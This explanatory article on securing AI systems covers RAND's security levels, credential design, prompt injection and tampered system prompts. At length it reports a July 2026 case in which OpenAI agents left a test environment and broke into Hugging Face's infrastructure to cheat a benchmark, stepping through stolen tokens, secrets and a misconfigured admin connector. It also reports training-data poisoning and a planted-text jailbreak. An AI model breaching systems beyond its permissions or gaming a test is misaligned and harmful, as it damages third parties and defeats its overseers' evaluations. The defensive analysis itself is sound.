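# Securing AI systems against unauthorised access

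## What to protect, and from whom

Securing AI systems against unauthorised access means keeping people and programs that lack permission from controlling AI models, the machines that run them, and the equipment that AI agents operate. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, such as passwords, encryption, activity logs and locked doors. AI adds some unusual things to defend. One file can hold the whole product of a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, and a program that reads incoming messages may also be able to shut down a server.

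Security engineers usually sort possible harms into losses of confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping data and systems free of tampering) and availability (keeping systems working). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Stealing a model compromises confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in one compromises integrity, and knocking a data centre offline compromises availability. The scheme fits less neatly when an intruder runs a model without paying for it or without its safeguards, but takes and changes nothing.

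### The parts of an AI system

The weights of a model are the numbers it acquires in training, and they encode what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, which published estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The owner cannot recover control of the weights once they are stolen. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

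Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may never notice. The trade publication SecurityWeek gave the example of a criminal who could study a copy of a bank's fraud-detection model to learn how to evade it. An intruder might instead alter the original weights, which could disrupt production if a factory relies on the model.

Weights sit on clusters, which are large groups of specialised processors linked by a fast network. A training cluster produces the model, and a serving cluster runs it for users. An intruder in the training cluster could copy a partly trained model, interfere with the training or stop it. An intruder in the serving cluster could read users' questions and the model's answers, or run the model at the owner's expense. Both clusters have to load the weights to work, so the weights could be stolen from either. The Foundation for American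 Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls this an unprecedented concentration of value, with weights, proprietary algorithms and training data in one facility.

Data pipelines collect, filter and store the material on which a model trains. They may hold private records, but alteration is a larger worry than theft. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of weakness in the components of generative AI systems and judged that training data carried the greatest overall risk. Bad data affects what the model learns, and therefore every product that uses the model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.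 They also describe how a security researcher put text in public code repositories, without ever entering the developer's network. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and users could then get round the model's safety limits.

An agent is a model with software tools that let it act, for example by sending a message, running a command or changing a setting. Whoever controls the agent can do whatever its tools allow. The control plane is the set of services that create, configure and stop the machines and programs in a cluster. An intruder with access to it could copy a disk, start new machines or delete the cluster, using the same commands that administrators issue every day. Operator tooling is the internal software that staff use to build, deploy, configure and monitor the system. A person who can alter the tool that installs new software can put a changed program on every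 server at once, and it will look like a normal update.

The control plane and operator tooling can reach every asset on a list of what to protect, but they are easy to leave off that list because they may contain no weights or customer data themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, recognises this in its July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The draft covers access and management as well as computation and storage, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

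### Credentials and permissions in one example

Suppose a company has forty web servers and an AI agent that monitors them. When a server stops responding, the agent sends the control plane a request to restart it. The request includes a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key or certificate. This agent's credential is a token, a piece of data that the company's systems issued to the agent.

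The control plane then makes two checks. Authentication checks who or what is making the request, in this case whether the token belongs to the restart agent. Authorisation checks whether that identity is allowed to do what it requests, such as restart server 12. Either check can let through a request that should be blocked. A stolen token passes authentication because the control plane checks the token, not who holds it. Authorisation lets through too much when permissions are too broad. If the company made the agent a full administrator because that was quicker to set up, a request to delete server 12 will also succeed.

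Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task needs. This agent needs permission to restart those forty servers, but not to delete them, read their disks or create new ones. An intruder who steals the token can still restart the servers repeatedly, which may cost the company a day's sales, but can't use the token to open a customer's file.

Intruders usually want more access than they start with. Privilege escalation means turning limited permissions into greater ones. If an engineer let the agent edit its own account during a test and forgot to remove that permission, an intruder could make the agent an administrator. Lateral movement means using access to one system to reach others. If server 12 holds a password for the customer database, an intruder who takes over the server can get into the database too, even though nobody gave the agent permission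 to access it.

Unlike a simple restart script, an AI agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The agent reads a failed server's logs to find out what went wrong, and those logs contain text from outside the company. If the injection works, the genuine agent sends the attacker's request with a valid token. Authentication succeeds, as it should, and the outcome depends on the agent's permissions.

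### Infrastructure that AI agents manage

The forty servers are a small example of AI-managed infrastructure, which means computers, networks or equipment that an AI agent can configure or operate through software tools. A larger example would be a cloud system in which an agent rents extra machines when traffic rises, installs updates and changes the rules about which networks may connect. In industry, an agent might adjust the cooling of a data centre or the speed of the pumps at a waterworks. If a model only recommends a pump speed and an engineer decides whether to set it, the pumps don't count as AI-managed.

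How much harm a permission can do depends on the system it applies to. A web server is usually back a minute or two after a restart, and if someone wrecks it, the company can rebuild it from a saved copy. Restarting a chemical plant's controller halfway through a batch could ruin the batch or leave a valve open, and a saved copy can't repair physical damage. In SecurityWeek's factory example, someone who alters the model that runs a production line can disrupt the line without holding a credential for the machinery. The owner has to protect the model, its inputs and its credentials, since any of them may give an attacker control of the equipment.

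### RAND's attackers and security levels

No organisation can defend everything against everyone, so it needs a way to describe how strong an attacker is and how strong a defence must be. RAND's 2024 report provides one. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. The report covers only how to prevent the theft, copying or imitation of the weights of the most advanced models. It excludes poisoned training data, attacks on availability and the misuse of a model through its normal interface.

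The report sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories, and each level requires everything in the levels below it. The last column lists a small selection of each level's measures.

| Level and attacker | Who this includes | Resources for one operation | Some measures the level adds |
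|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 against OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 against OC2 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 against OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but real access | Narrow software interfaces to the weights; approval by several people for sensitive access |
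| SL4 against OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
| SL5 against OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone |

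Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means running a program in hardware-protected memory designed to stop the machine's owner from reading it. Because some defences are expected to fail, the higher levels also call for independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND defines its highest security level less confidently than its lowest. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its category, so some could still succeed. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the 2024 report's lead author, Sella Nevo, attributes this to the leading states' ability to spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks against the same target.

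Behind the levels lies a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways in which an attacker can get closer to the weights. RAND groups them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on a machine
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by deceiving an employee
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
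- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- supply chain attacks, through the equipment, software and vendors that the company relies on
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the job applicants

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the vector it addresses, and adjusted the final lists through further consultation. Eight of the vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher only for OC4 or OC5. A company needs to defend against those eight only if it expects attackers such as a foreign intelligence service, rather than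 just criminals and its own staff.

Each of the nine categories gives an attacker a separate way in, so strong defences in one do not make up for weak defences in another. For example, excellent encryption does not help if an engineer has left an unencrypted copy on an old server.

The security levels are informed opinion, and RAND presents them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The OC categories also measure attackers in terms of human specialists, and AI may be making that a poor measure. Nevo said in July 2026 that AI models able to break into an entire business network, with no skill needed from the person directing them, could be widespread within a year.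 An amateur with such a model would have an OC1 budget but the capabilities of a much stronger category, so a company that had chosen its defences by the attacker's budget would be under-protected.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND called SL5, the highest security level, "currently not possible". Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that RAND's researchers say organisations can build today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitions inside the facility and on data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. Because it requires tight limits, including little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. The design covers only running models that have already been trained. RAND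 recommends detailed design and a prototype as the next steps, so the claim that such facilities can be built today is still untested.

Training at SL5 looks harder. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry non-profit separate from RAND, published a first draft of a standard that includes training and research. The task force aims to make SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) leaves some large questions open, including whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against a leading state. If not, companies that train one model across several sites would have to carry much of the data between them on encrypted drives.

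RAND has also extended the scheme from weights to research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors for these ideas and gives them their own five levels, separate from the levels for weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity that maps the threats and defines levels of protection, so anyone who applies SL1 to SL5 to a data pipeline or an agent is using a scale that RAND designed for theft.

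### A worked inventory

Despite that caution, the levels are useful for planning. A hypothetical company trains an advanced model, sells access to it, and uses the restart agent described above. Its security team lists each asset, the worst thing an intruder could do with it, and the strongest attacker who would plausibly target it.

| Asset | Worst outcome | Attacker to plan for | Level chosen |
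|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | Copying | State-backed groups (OC4) | SL4 |
| Clusters that hold those weights, with their control plane and operator tooling | Copying the weights; altering or stopping the model | State-backed groups (OC4) | SL4 |
| Training data pipeline | Alteration | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | SL3, plus checks on where the data came from |
| Customer database | Reading | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | SL3 |
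| Restart agent and the forty web servers | Stopping the service | Professional opportunists (OC2) | SL2 |
| An older model whose weights the company has published | Alteration of the copy that customers download | Professional opportunists (OC2) | SL2 for integrity; no secrecy needed |

Some of these choices are debatable. Banerjee and Aarne list states among the likely perpetrators of data poisoning, and the company would have good reason to move the pipeline up a level if it sold coding agents to government departments. The last row is based on a point in RAND's 2024 report that keeping particular copies of a model secret has no value once the model is public.

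If the company applied SL2 to everything for simplicity, its model weights would be underprotected. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, even though RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and it assumes an outside attacker with $10,000 to spend. The weights are worth far more than that. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, so an OC3 group that spent its full $1 million would pay a little over 1 per cent of the training cost, and an OC4 operation that spent $10 million would pay about 13 per cent. RAND points out that the real cost to a state is lower still, because it can reuse tools it has already built for other targets.

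Applying SL4 everywhere fails for the opposite reason, because it overprotects the less sensitive systems. RAND expects SL4 to include source code audits for all hardware in use, a ban on unauthorised devices and vetting of investors. The engineers who look after forty web servers would work under rules meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, which would cost the company money and slow their work. Applying SL3 everywhere would suit the database, but it would leave the weights vulnerable to states and still overspend on the web servers.

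Organisations that take security seriously tend to plan for several security levels at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues separates systems within a single network. Systems that handle the most sensitive weights sit in small enclaves where only tested and signed code may run, while AI models carry out research experiments in confined areas of the wider network.

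Different security levels only work if attackers can't use lateral movement to get from a lower level to a higher one. Server 12, in the earlier example, kept a password for the customer database. As long as the password stays there, an attacker who breaks into an SL2 machine can open an SL3 asset, so the company must either remove the password or bring the web servers up to SL3. Removing it is much cheaper. The table puts the control plane at SL4 for the same reason, although it holds no weights. If an engineer later lets the restart agent restart machines in the serving cluster as well, the agent's token becomes a credential for the SL4 zone and needs SL4 protection.

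## How an intruder gains control of an AI system

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed the pattern of the password left on server 12, on a much larger scale. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and its servers process those files, for example to show visitors the first few rows of a dataset. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which had got out of a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Starting with some users' leaked tokens, they gained administrator access between 11 and 13 July to parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the machines that run the live service.

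Both companies have published long accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were involved. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. The accounts agree on the main chain of events but differ on some details.

### Leaked tokens and a worker that held secrets

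On 10 July one of the agents found 14 valid user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, according to OpenAI. Each token let its holder upload files in a user's name. The agent posted the tokens where other agents could pick them up.

A scanner that searches public uploads for tokens and cancels any it finds could have made all 14 tokens useless. It might not have kept the intruders out for long, because anyone can open an account on the site and upload a dataset. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence, reports that agents also tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that block automated sign-ups. Cancelling the tokens would have made it harder to get in, but Hugging Face would still have had to assume that some uploads were hostile.

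At 04:35 UTC on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later a worker, a program that takes jobs from a queue, opened it. The dataset referred to files on the worker itself, and the worker returned their contents as if they were rows of data, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The intruders had not yet run any commands on Hugging Face's machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's account, Hugging Face checked the remote addresses that datasets pointed to but not local files.

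The worker should not have been able to read local files on a stranger's behalf or to read production credentials. Blocking access to local files would have fixed only one flaw, and by that afternoon agents had found two more in the same service, one that leaked part of a worker's memory and one that let a dataset run commands. Removing the worker's access to the credentials would have made all three flaws much less useful. A worker only needs permission to read one dataset for a few seconds to show a few rows.

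The first command ran on a worker at 16:07 UTC, and the intruders eventually ran code on 41 workers. This was possible because the service ran part of a dataset's configuration as code instead of reading it as data. Hugging Face has since fixed this flaw. If each job had run in its own isolated environment, with no secrets in it and nothing kept after the job ended, a malicious dataset could have damaged little beyond its own job.

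Limits on egress, which is data leaving a machine or network, would have helped only in part. The workers fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted the results back to it. A rule that allows only approved destinations would have let this traffic through, because the workers had to contact the site for their normal work, but it would have blocked the paste sites and other public services that noze also lists among the intruders' channels. To close the dataset channel, Hugging Face would have had to let its workers read from the site but not write to it.

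### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's workers run under Kubernetes, widely used software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines, called nodes, and restarts programs that fail. Each program runs in a pod, a compartment with its own files and network settings. An intruder inside a pod should see only that pod, but someone with root access (complete control) on the node can read everything in every pod on it.

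The intruders crossed from pod to node in the early evening of 11 July. Cloud providers offer a metadata service that gives programs temporary credentials in the name of the machine they run on. Hugging Face's pods could reach this service, so an intruder in a pod could use the node's identity. The company blocked that access across the cluster after the incident, according to noze. The cluster also accepted a request to create a pod with the node's entire disk attached, which gave the intruders root access at 19:53 UTC. Kubernetes can refuse such requests through admission controls, which are rules it applies before starting anything, and Hugging Face has tightened these too. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node, while noze describes the intruders spreading across eleven.

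Narrow permissions stopped one of the agents at this stage. It obtained a node's temporary credentials and could read details of that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for a list of everything else and for stored passwords. Other agents got further by using a node's identity to request new tokens for other programs. Least privilege therefore has to cover the credentials an identity can obtain as well as the data it can read.

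Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and the intruders could read many of those in the production cluster. By 20:18 UTC they had a private key for the company's code repositories and a key to its internal network. Over the next day they added database passwords, several kinds of token for the staff messaging system, and dozens of keys to outside services. They also took a signing key, which a system uses to issue tokens that others accept as genuine. They made their own tokens with it, and on 12 July they used one to download a 731 MB private file of test material from a user's account.

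Hugging Face could have limited this step by letting each program read only the Secrets it uses. A program that displays datasets does not need the key to the code repositories or a signing key. A signing key is more useful to a thief than any single token because the thief can keep making new tokens with it.

The intruding agents gained their widest permission late that evening, when they used a worker's token to read the credential of a connector, part of the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The credential let them list about 54 clusters that the tool could connect to. noze reports that several clusters shared this connector, and that a setup error had placed the connector's account in the group with unrestricted rights. OpenAI describes the result as "administrator-equivalent" access, which the agents used at first only to list what was there. Early on 12 July they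 created a privileged pod in one connected cluster and another pod in a second.

A separate connector for each cluster, with only the rights its users need, would have kept the intruders inside the cluster where they started. A regular review of every account with unrestricted rights would probably have caught the error, since there should be few such accounts. noze considers this one setting more valuable to the intruders than all the previously unknown software flaws they used. However, the intruders already had the repository and network keys when they read the connector's credential, so a correctly limited connector would have protected the other clusters but not the source code.

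According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to get from the first command in one pod to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters. The escalation began on a Saturday afternoon and ended early on Sunday, UTC.

### The internal network and the source code

Hugging Face's staff use a virtual private network (VPN), which lets enrolled devices reach internal services as if they were in the same building. The intruders used the stolen key, which belonged to an automated process, to enrol a compromised node at 21:23 UTC on 11 July. The next evening they enrolled a machine outside the company, from which they could reach 181 devices, according to noze. The key would have been useless to them if it had worked only once, worked only for machines the company already knew, or required a person to approve each new device.

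Hugging Face restricted access to its code repositories by network location, so an intruder needed VPN access as well as the repository key. Both the VPN key and the repository key were in Secrets that the intruders could read. Just before 01:00 UTC on 13 July, the agents downloaded four private repositories.

OpenAI says that the agents also modified code in a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered the process that automatically builds and tests new code. The change never reached a release. The stolen repository credential allowed changes to the code, and a read-only one would have prevented the attempt. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, the intruders did have write access, but a review found no unauthorised changes or branches. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI adds that the branch holding the change no longer exists, but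 neither company has explained the difference.

The intruders' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off their network access.

### What the intruders reached

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's own summary of the damage. The table combines that summary with the findings of OpenAI, noze and Swarm traces.

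| Asset | What the intruders did | What they did not do, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' models and datasets | Read five datasets, all apparently linked to the test | Alter any model, dataset or application that customers use |
| Database behind the dataset service | Read it, including records of search queries | Write to it |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and modified one | Get a change merged or released |
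| Published software packages | Gained write access to parts of the process that produces them | Alter the packages, which match their expected fingerprints |
| Staff messaging | Obtained tokens and searched Slack for information about the test | |

Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* describes how intruders obtained credentials for production databases and began to map their addresses. A list of permitted network addresses kept them out of the main production database. A location check failed to protect the source code, however, because the intruders could enrol a machine in the VPN and connect from a permitted location. The security of such controls depends on who can add a machine to the trusted network.

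The entries in the last column are less certain than the rest. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was taken. Some data was certainly taken. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that researchers retrieved 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. Those files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, but cautions that its data lack a small fraction of the activity.

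The limited damage is also weak evidence of how well the defences worked, because the agents were after one set of answers. Fortune (2026) reported that when they tried destructive commands on Hugging Face's cloud accounts, they used a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal group with the same administrator access could have deleted machines or read far more of what customers store there.

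### Interfaces open to the internet

The intruders at Hugging Face had to find tokens and then flaws. An outsider can run commands on some systems with much less effort, because their owners leave an administrative or programming interface open to the internet.

One example is the application that the agents used as their base for the attack. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and it tested code for anyone who sent it some, without requiring a login. On 9 July an agent exploited the application, gained root access to the customer's container (a compartment similar to a pod), and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal says that neither its own platform nor the isolation between customers was breached. Requiring a login would have kept out anyone without a credential. Because the application existed to run other people's code, its owner also needed to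 stop that code from contacting the rest of the internet, which would have made the application useless as a base.

The security company Sysdig recorded a similar opening in an attack that it attributes to an AI agent. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes how the attacker exploited a flaw in a marimo notebook, a web page on which programmers write and run code, and took the contents of an internal database within an hour. The notebook was open to the public internet. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker found two cloud credentials on the notebook's host machine and used them to fetch another key from the victim's store of secrets. Programmers often give a notebook credentials for real data so that they can analyse it there. Putting this notebook behind a VPN would have hidden the flaw from outsiders. Short-lived credentials with access to one dataset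 would have limited the theft even if someone had found a way in.

Control panels for AI agents can have the same weakness. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb found that Cairn, an open-source program for directing groups of agents, comes with no authentication. slabb identifies Cairn as the program behind break-ins at more than 100 companies, which Reuters reported. If a company put such a panel on the internet to direct its own agents, a visitor could also give those agents orders, without having their tokens or exploiting a software flaw.

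An open interface fails at authentication because it doesn't verify who is calling. Hugging Face's systems did verify callers, but the intruders presented valid credentials, and authorisation then allowed those credentials to do too much. A company responding to the Hugging Face incident should therefore limit what credentials can do rather than add stronger logins, while a company with an exposed notebook should start with the login and the network.

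### Altered system prompts

An intruder can also take control of an AI system by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. The prompt might set out which subjects a customer assistant may discuss, which data it must keep private and when it should use its tools. A database is a convenient place to store the prompt because staff can edit it there without installing new software.

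Suppose the company with forty web servers keeps the restart agent's system prompt in its customer database, and the password on server 12 allows writing as well as reading. An intruder on server 12 changes the agent's instruction from restarting any server that has stopped responding to restarting every server once an hour. The agent sends the requests with its genuine token, and it has permission to restart servers, so authentication and authorisation both succeed. A security team that checked only the model's weights and the agent's program would find nothing wrong, because neither has changed.

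Prompt injection can have much the same effect as changing the system prompt, but the attacker has to get the model to read a log file, an email or other material, and a well-trained model may be less likely to follow instructions it finds there. A changed system prompt looks to the model like the company's own instructions, and it affects every conversation until someone restores the original.

OpenAI's report contains some evidence of how much a system prompt can affect a model's behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of security test. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result does not isolate the prompt's effect. Still, it suggests that a company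 which relies on such instructions for safety should protect them as carefully as it protects code, because an intruder who can edit them may be able to remove that safeguard.

Other stored text can also influence a model. In OpenAI's test environment, agents left notes for one another in a shared file store meant for software packages. OpenAI names those notes as one reason the agents that read them departed from their assigned tasks. A system prompt has authority that the notes lacked, so one stored in a database that many programs can edit would be a more powerful version of the same channel.

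The remedies are ordinary security measures. The program that runs the agent should have permission to read the system prompt but not to change it. Changes to the prompt should go through the same review as changes to software, including approval by a second person. The program should also verify the prompt's digital signature before using it. In the example, the web server's database password should not give access to the prompt. If these measures fail, the agent's permissions still limit what an intruder can do by altering the prompt.

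### How new the attack was

Security specialists largely agree that the intruders at Hugging Face used familiar methods. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and matches each to a technique in MITRE's public catalogue. Akamai says none of them would have looked unusual in a security test in 2015. Elastic also calls the path familiar and says its detection rules already look for such behaviour. Both companies sell security products and gain from describing the attack as something their customers can handle. The chain of events still supports their view, because leaked tokens, readable keys and an account with excessive rights are old problems.

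Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, goes further and calls the incident a failure of security operations rather than a demonstration of AI capability. He mainly criticises OpenAI's test environment, where every agent could reach one shared service with network access. The connector at Hugging Face supports his argument equally well. However, he leaves out that a familiar technique can exploit an unknown flaw. The agents discovered weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset service and were using them within hours, so installing every available software update would not have closed them.

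SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a middle position, describing the techniques as mundane but the autonomy as unusual. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's early account as marketing until someone corroborated it, and noted that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks in tests like the one the agents were taking. Both points have weakened since. Hugging Face's logs and the files that outside researchers recovered now support much of the account. OpenAI's August report says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which implies that they had solved the other 700 at least once. That count covers many attempts by many models, so it can't be compared with a single-attempt success rate. However, an attacker who can run hundreds of agents also gets many attempts, and may need only one to succeed.

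Programs have also spread without human direction before. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, though he does so to ask why nobody had charged OpenAI under computer crime law. The worm carried a small, fixed set of methods and could not invent another when they failed. The agents kept changing their approach and passed on what worked, so agents in separate test runs repeated the trick of making a worker reveal its files.

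The agents kept going even though most of their actions failed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, lists 17,613 recovered actions. noze gives 7,677 for 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. A human team would have tired of failing or moved to an easier target. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Willison concludes that the best models, without guardrails, will find an exploit wherever one exists. That claim is too strong given the 198 unsolved tasks, although some of those may have no solution.

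The more paths an attacker tries, the more likely it is that one will work. Suppose each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* paths works is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for a human team that tries 100 paths and over 99 per cent for a group of agents that tries 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, since the agents learn from their failures and many paths have no chance at all, so the figures are only an illustration. But they suggest that a company can no longer reasonably expect an obscure mistake, such as the connector's excessive rights, to go unnoticed when agents can test thousands of paths in a weekend. Removing the excessive rights still works, because that path then has no chance of success, however many times the agents try it.

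## Issuing and limiting credentials

The intruders at Hugging Face got furthest with valid credentials that gave too much access or were stored where an intruder could read them. A company largely determines both risks when it issues a credential and decides how long it will work, where to keep it, who will share it and what it will permit. An engineer in a hurry might give the restart agent a permanent key, save it in a settings file, let the backup program use it too and give it full administrator rights, but each of these shortcuts has a safer alternative.

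### Static keys or short-lived tokens

A static key is a fixed string of characters that works until somebody cancels it. An engineer creates it once and pastes it into the program that needs it. A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, so the program has to keep requesting new ones. The company must run a service that issues tokens, and if that service fails, the programs that depend on it soon stop working.

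Static keys would be less dangerous if their owners reliably cancelled them. In January 2026 GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets (passwords, keys and tokens that must stay confidential), retested valid secrets it had first found in 2022, and 64 per cent still worked. If the rate was steady, owners cancelled a little over a tenth of the remaining secrets each year. People who leak keys are probably less careful than average, so other owners may cancel theirs more reliably. But GitGuardian also reports that 60.4 per cent of identities held long-lived secrets.

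Large software companies can also fail to cancel stolen credentials. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, someone used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish malicious software packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced them, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 code repositories. Credentials that expired after a day would have been useless for the second attack, even if nobody had cancelled them.

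### Stored secrets or workload identity

A program must prove its identity before it can get its first short-lived token. If it does so with a password saved on disk, anyone who steals the password can request tokens too. Workload identity, which is an identity issued to a running program, avoids this because the program needs no stored password or key.

The method relies on the platform that starts the program, such as a cloud provider or Kubernetes. The platform can identify which program it started, on which machine and under which account. When the restart agent needs a token, it requests a signed statement of these facts from the platform. The agent passes the statement to the company's token service, which verifies the signature and returns a token that lasts, say, ten minutes. The agent's code and settings files therefore don't need to contain any credentials that could be stolen.

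Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, its version of this method, wherever a service supports them. For other applications, Microsoft advises companies to store secrets safely, renew them and limit how long they last.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets leaked in code on public pages of GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, in 2025 (Help Net Security, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). The count doesn't show how many of them gave access to anything valuable. GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file, so deleting a secret from the file doesn't remove it from the site, and the owner has to cancel it.

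AI coding agents have created a new way for credentials to leak. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes the security company Apiiro's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a developer approves a command and tells the agent not to ask again, Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-written the change that exposed the file. Secret-scanning programs often missed these leaks because they look for the distinctive formats of keys, and a password in a command can be an ordinary word.

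### Shared or individual accounts

If the restart agent, the backup program and three engineers all use one account, the logs show the account's name but not who used it. The account must have every permission that any of the five needs. If someone steals its password, the company can't cancel it without locking out all five. Separate accounts solve these problems but take more work to manage, especially now that accounts for programs and machines outnumber employees 109 to 1, according to GitGuardian.

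A default password is an extreme case of a shared credential, because everyone who has installed the software or read its manual knows it. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 gateways, which pass a company's requests to several AI providers and store its keys for them. Of these, 294 accepted the example administrator key, which exposed the provider keys they stored.

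Weak passwords have a similar effect. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how an unsophisticated criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the devices. The attacker looked for management interfaces that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, without a second factor such as a code from a phone.

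### Broad or narrow scope

The scope of a credential is the set of actions it permits and the resources it gives access to. The Hacker News' *Grafana GitHub Token Breach Led to Codebase Download and Extortion Attempt* (2026) describes an intruder who used one token to download the source code of Grafana, a monitoring software company, and then demanded money not to publish it. A token limited to one repository, or to posting comments, would have been much less useful for extortion.

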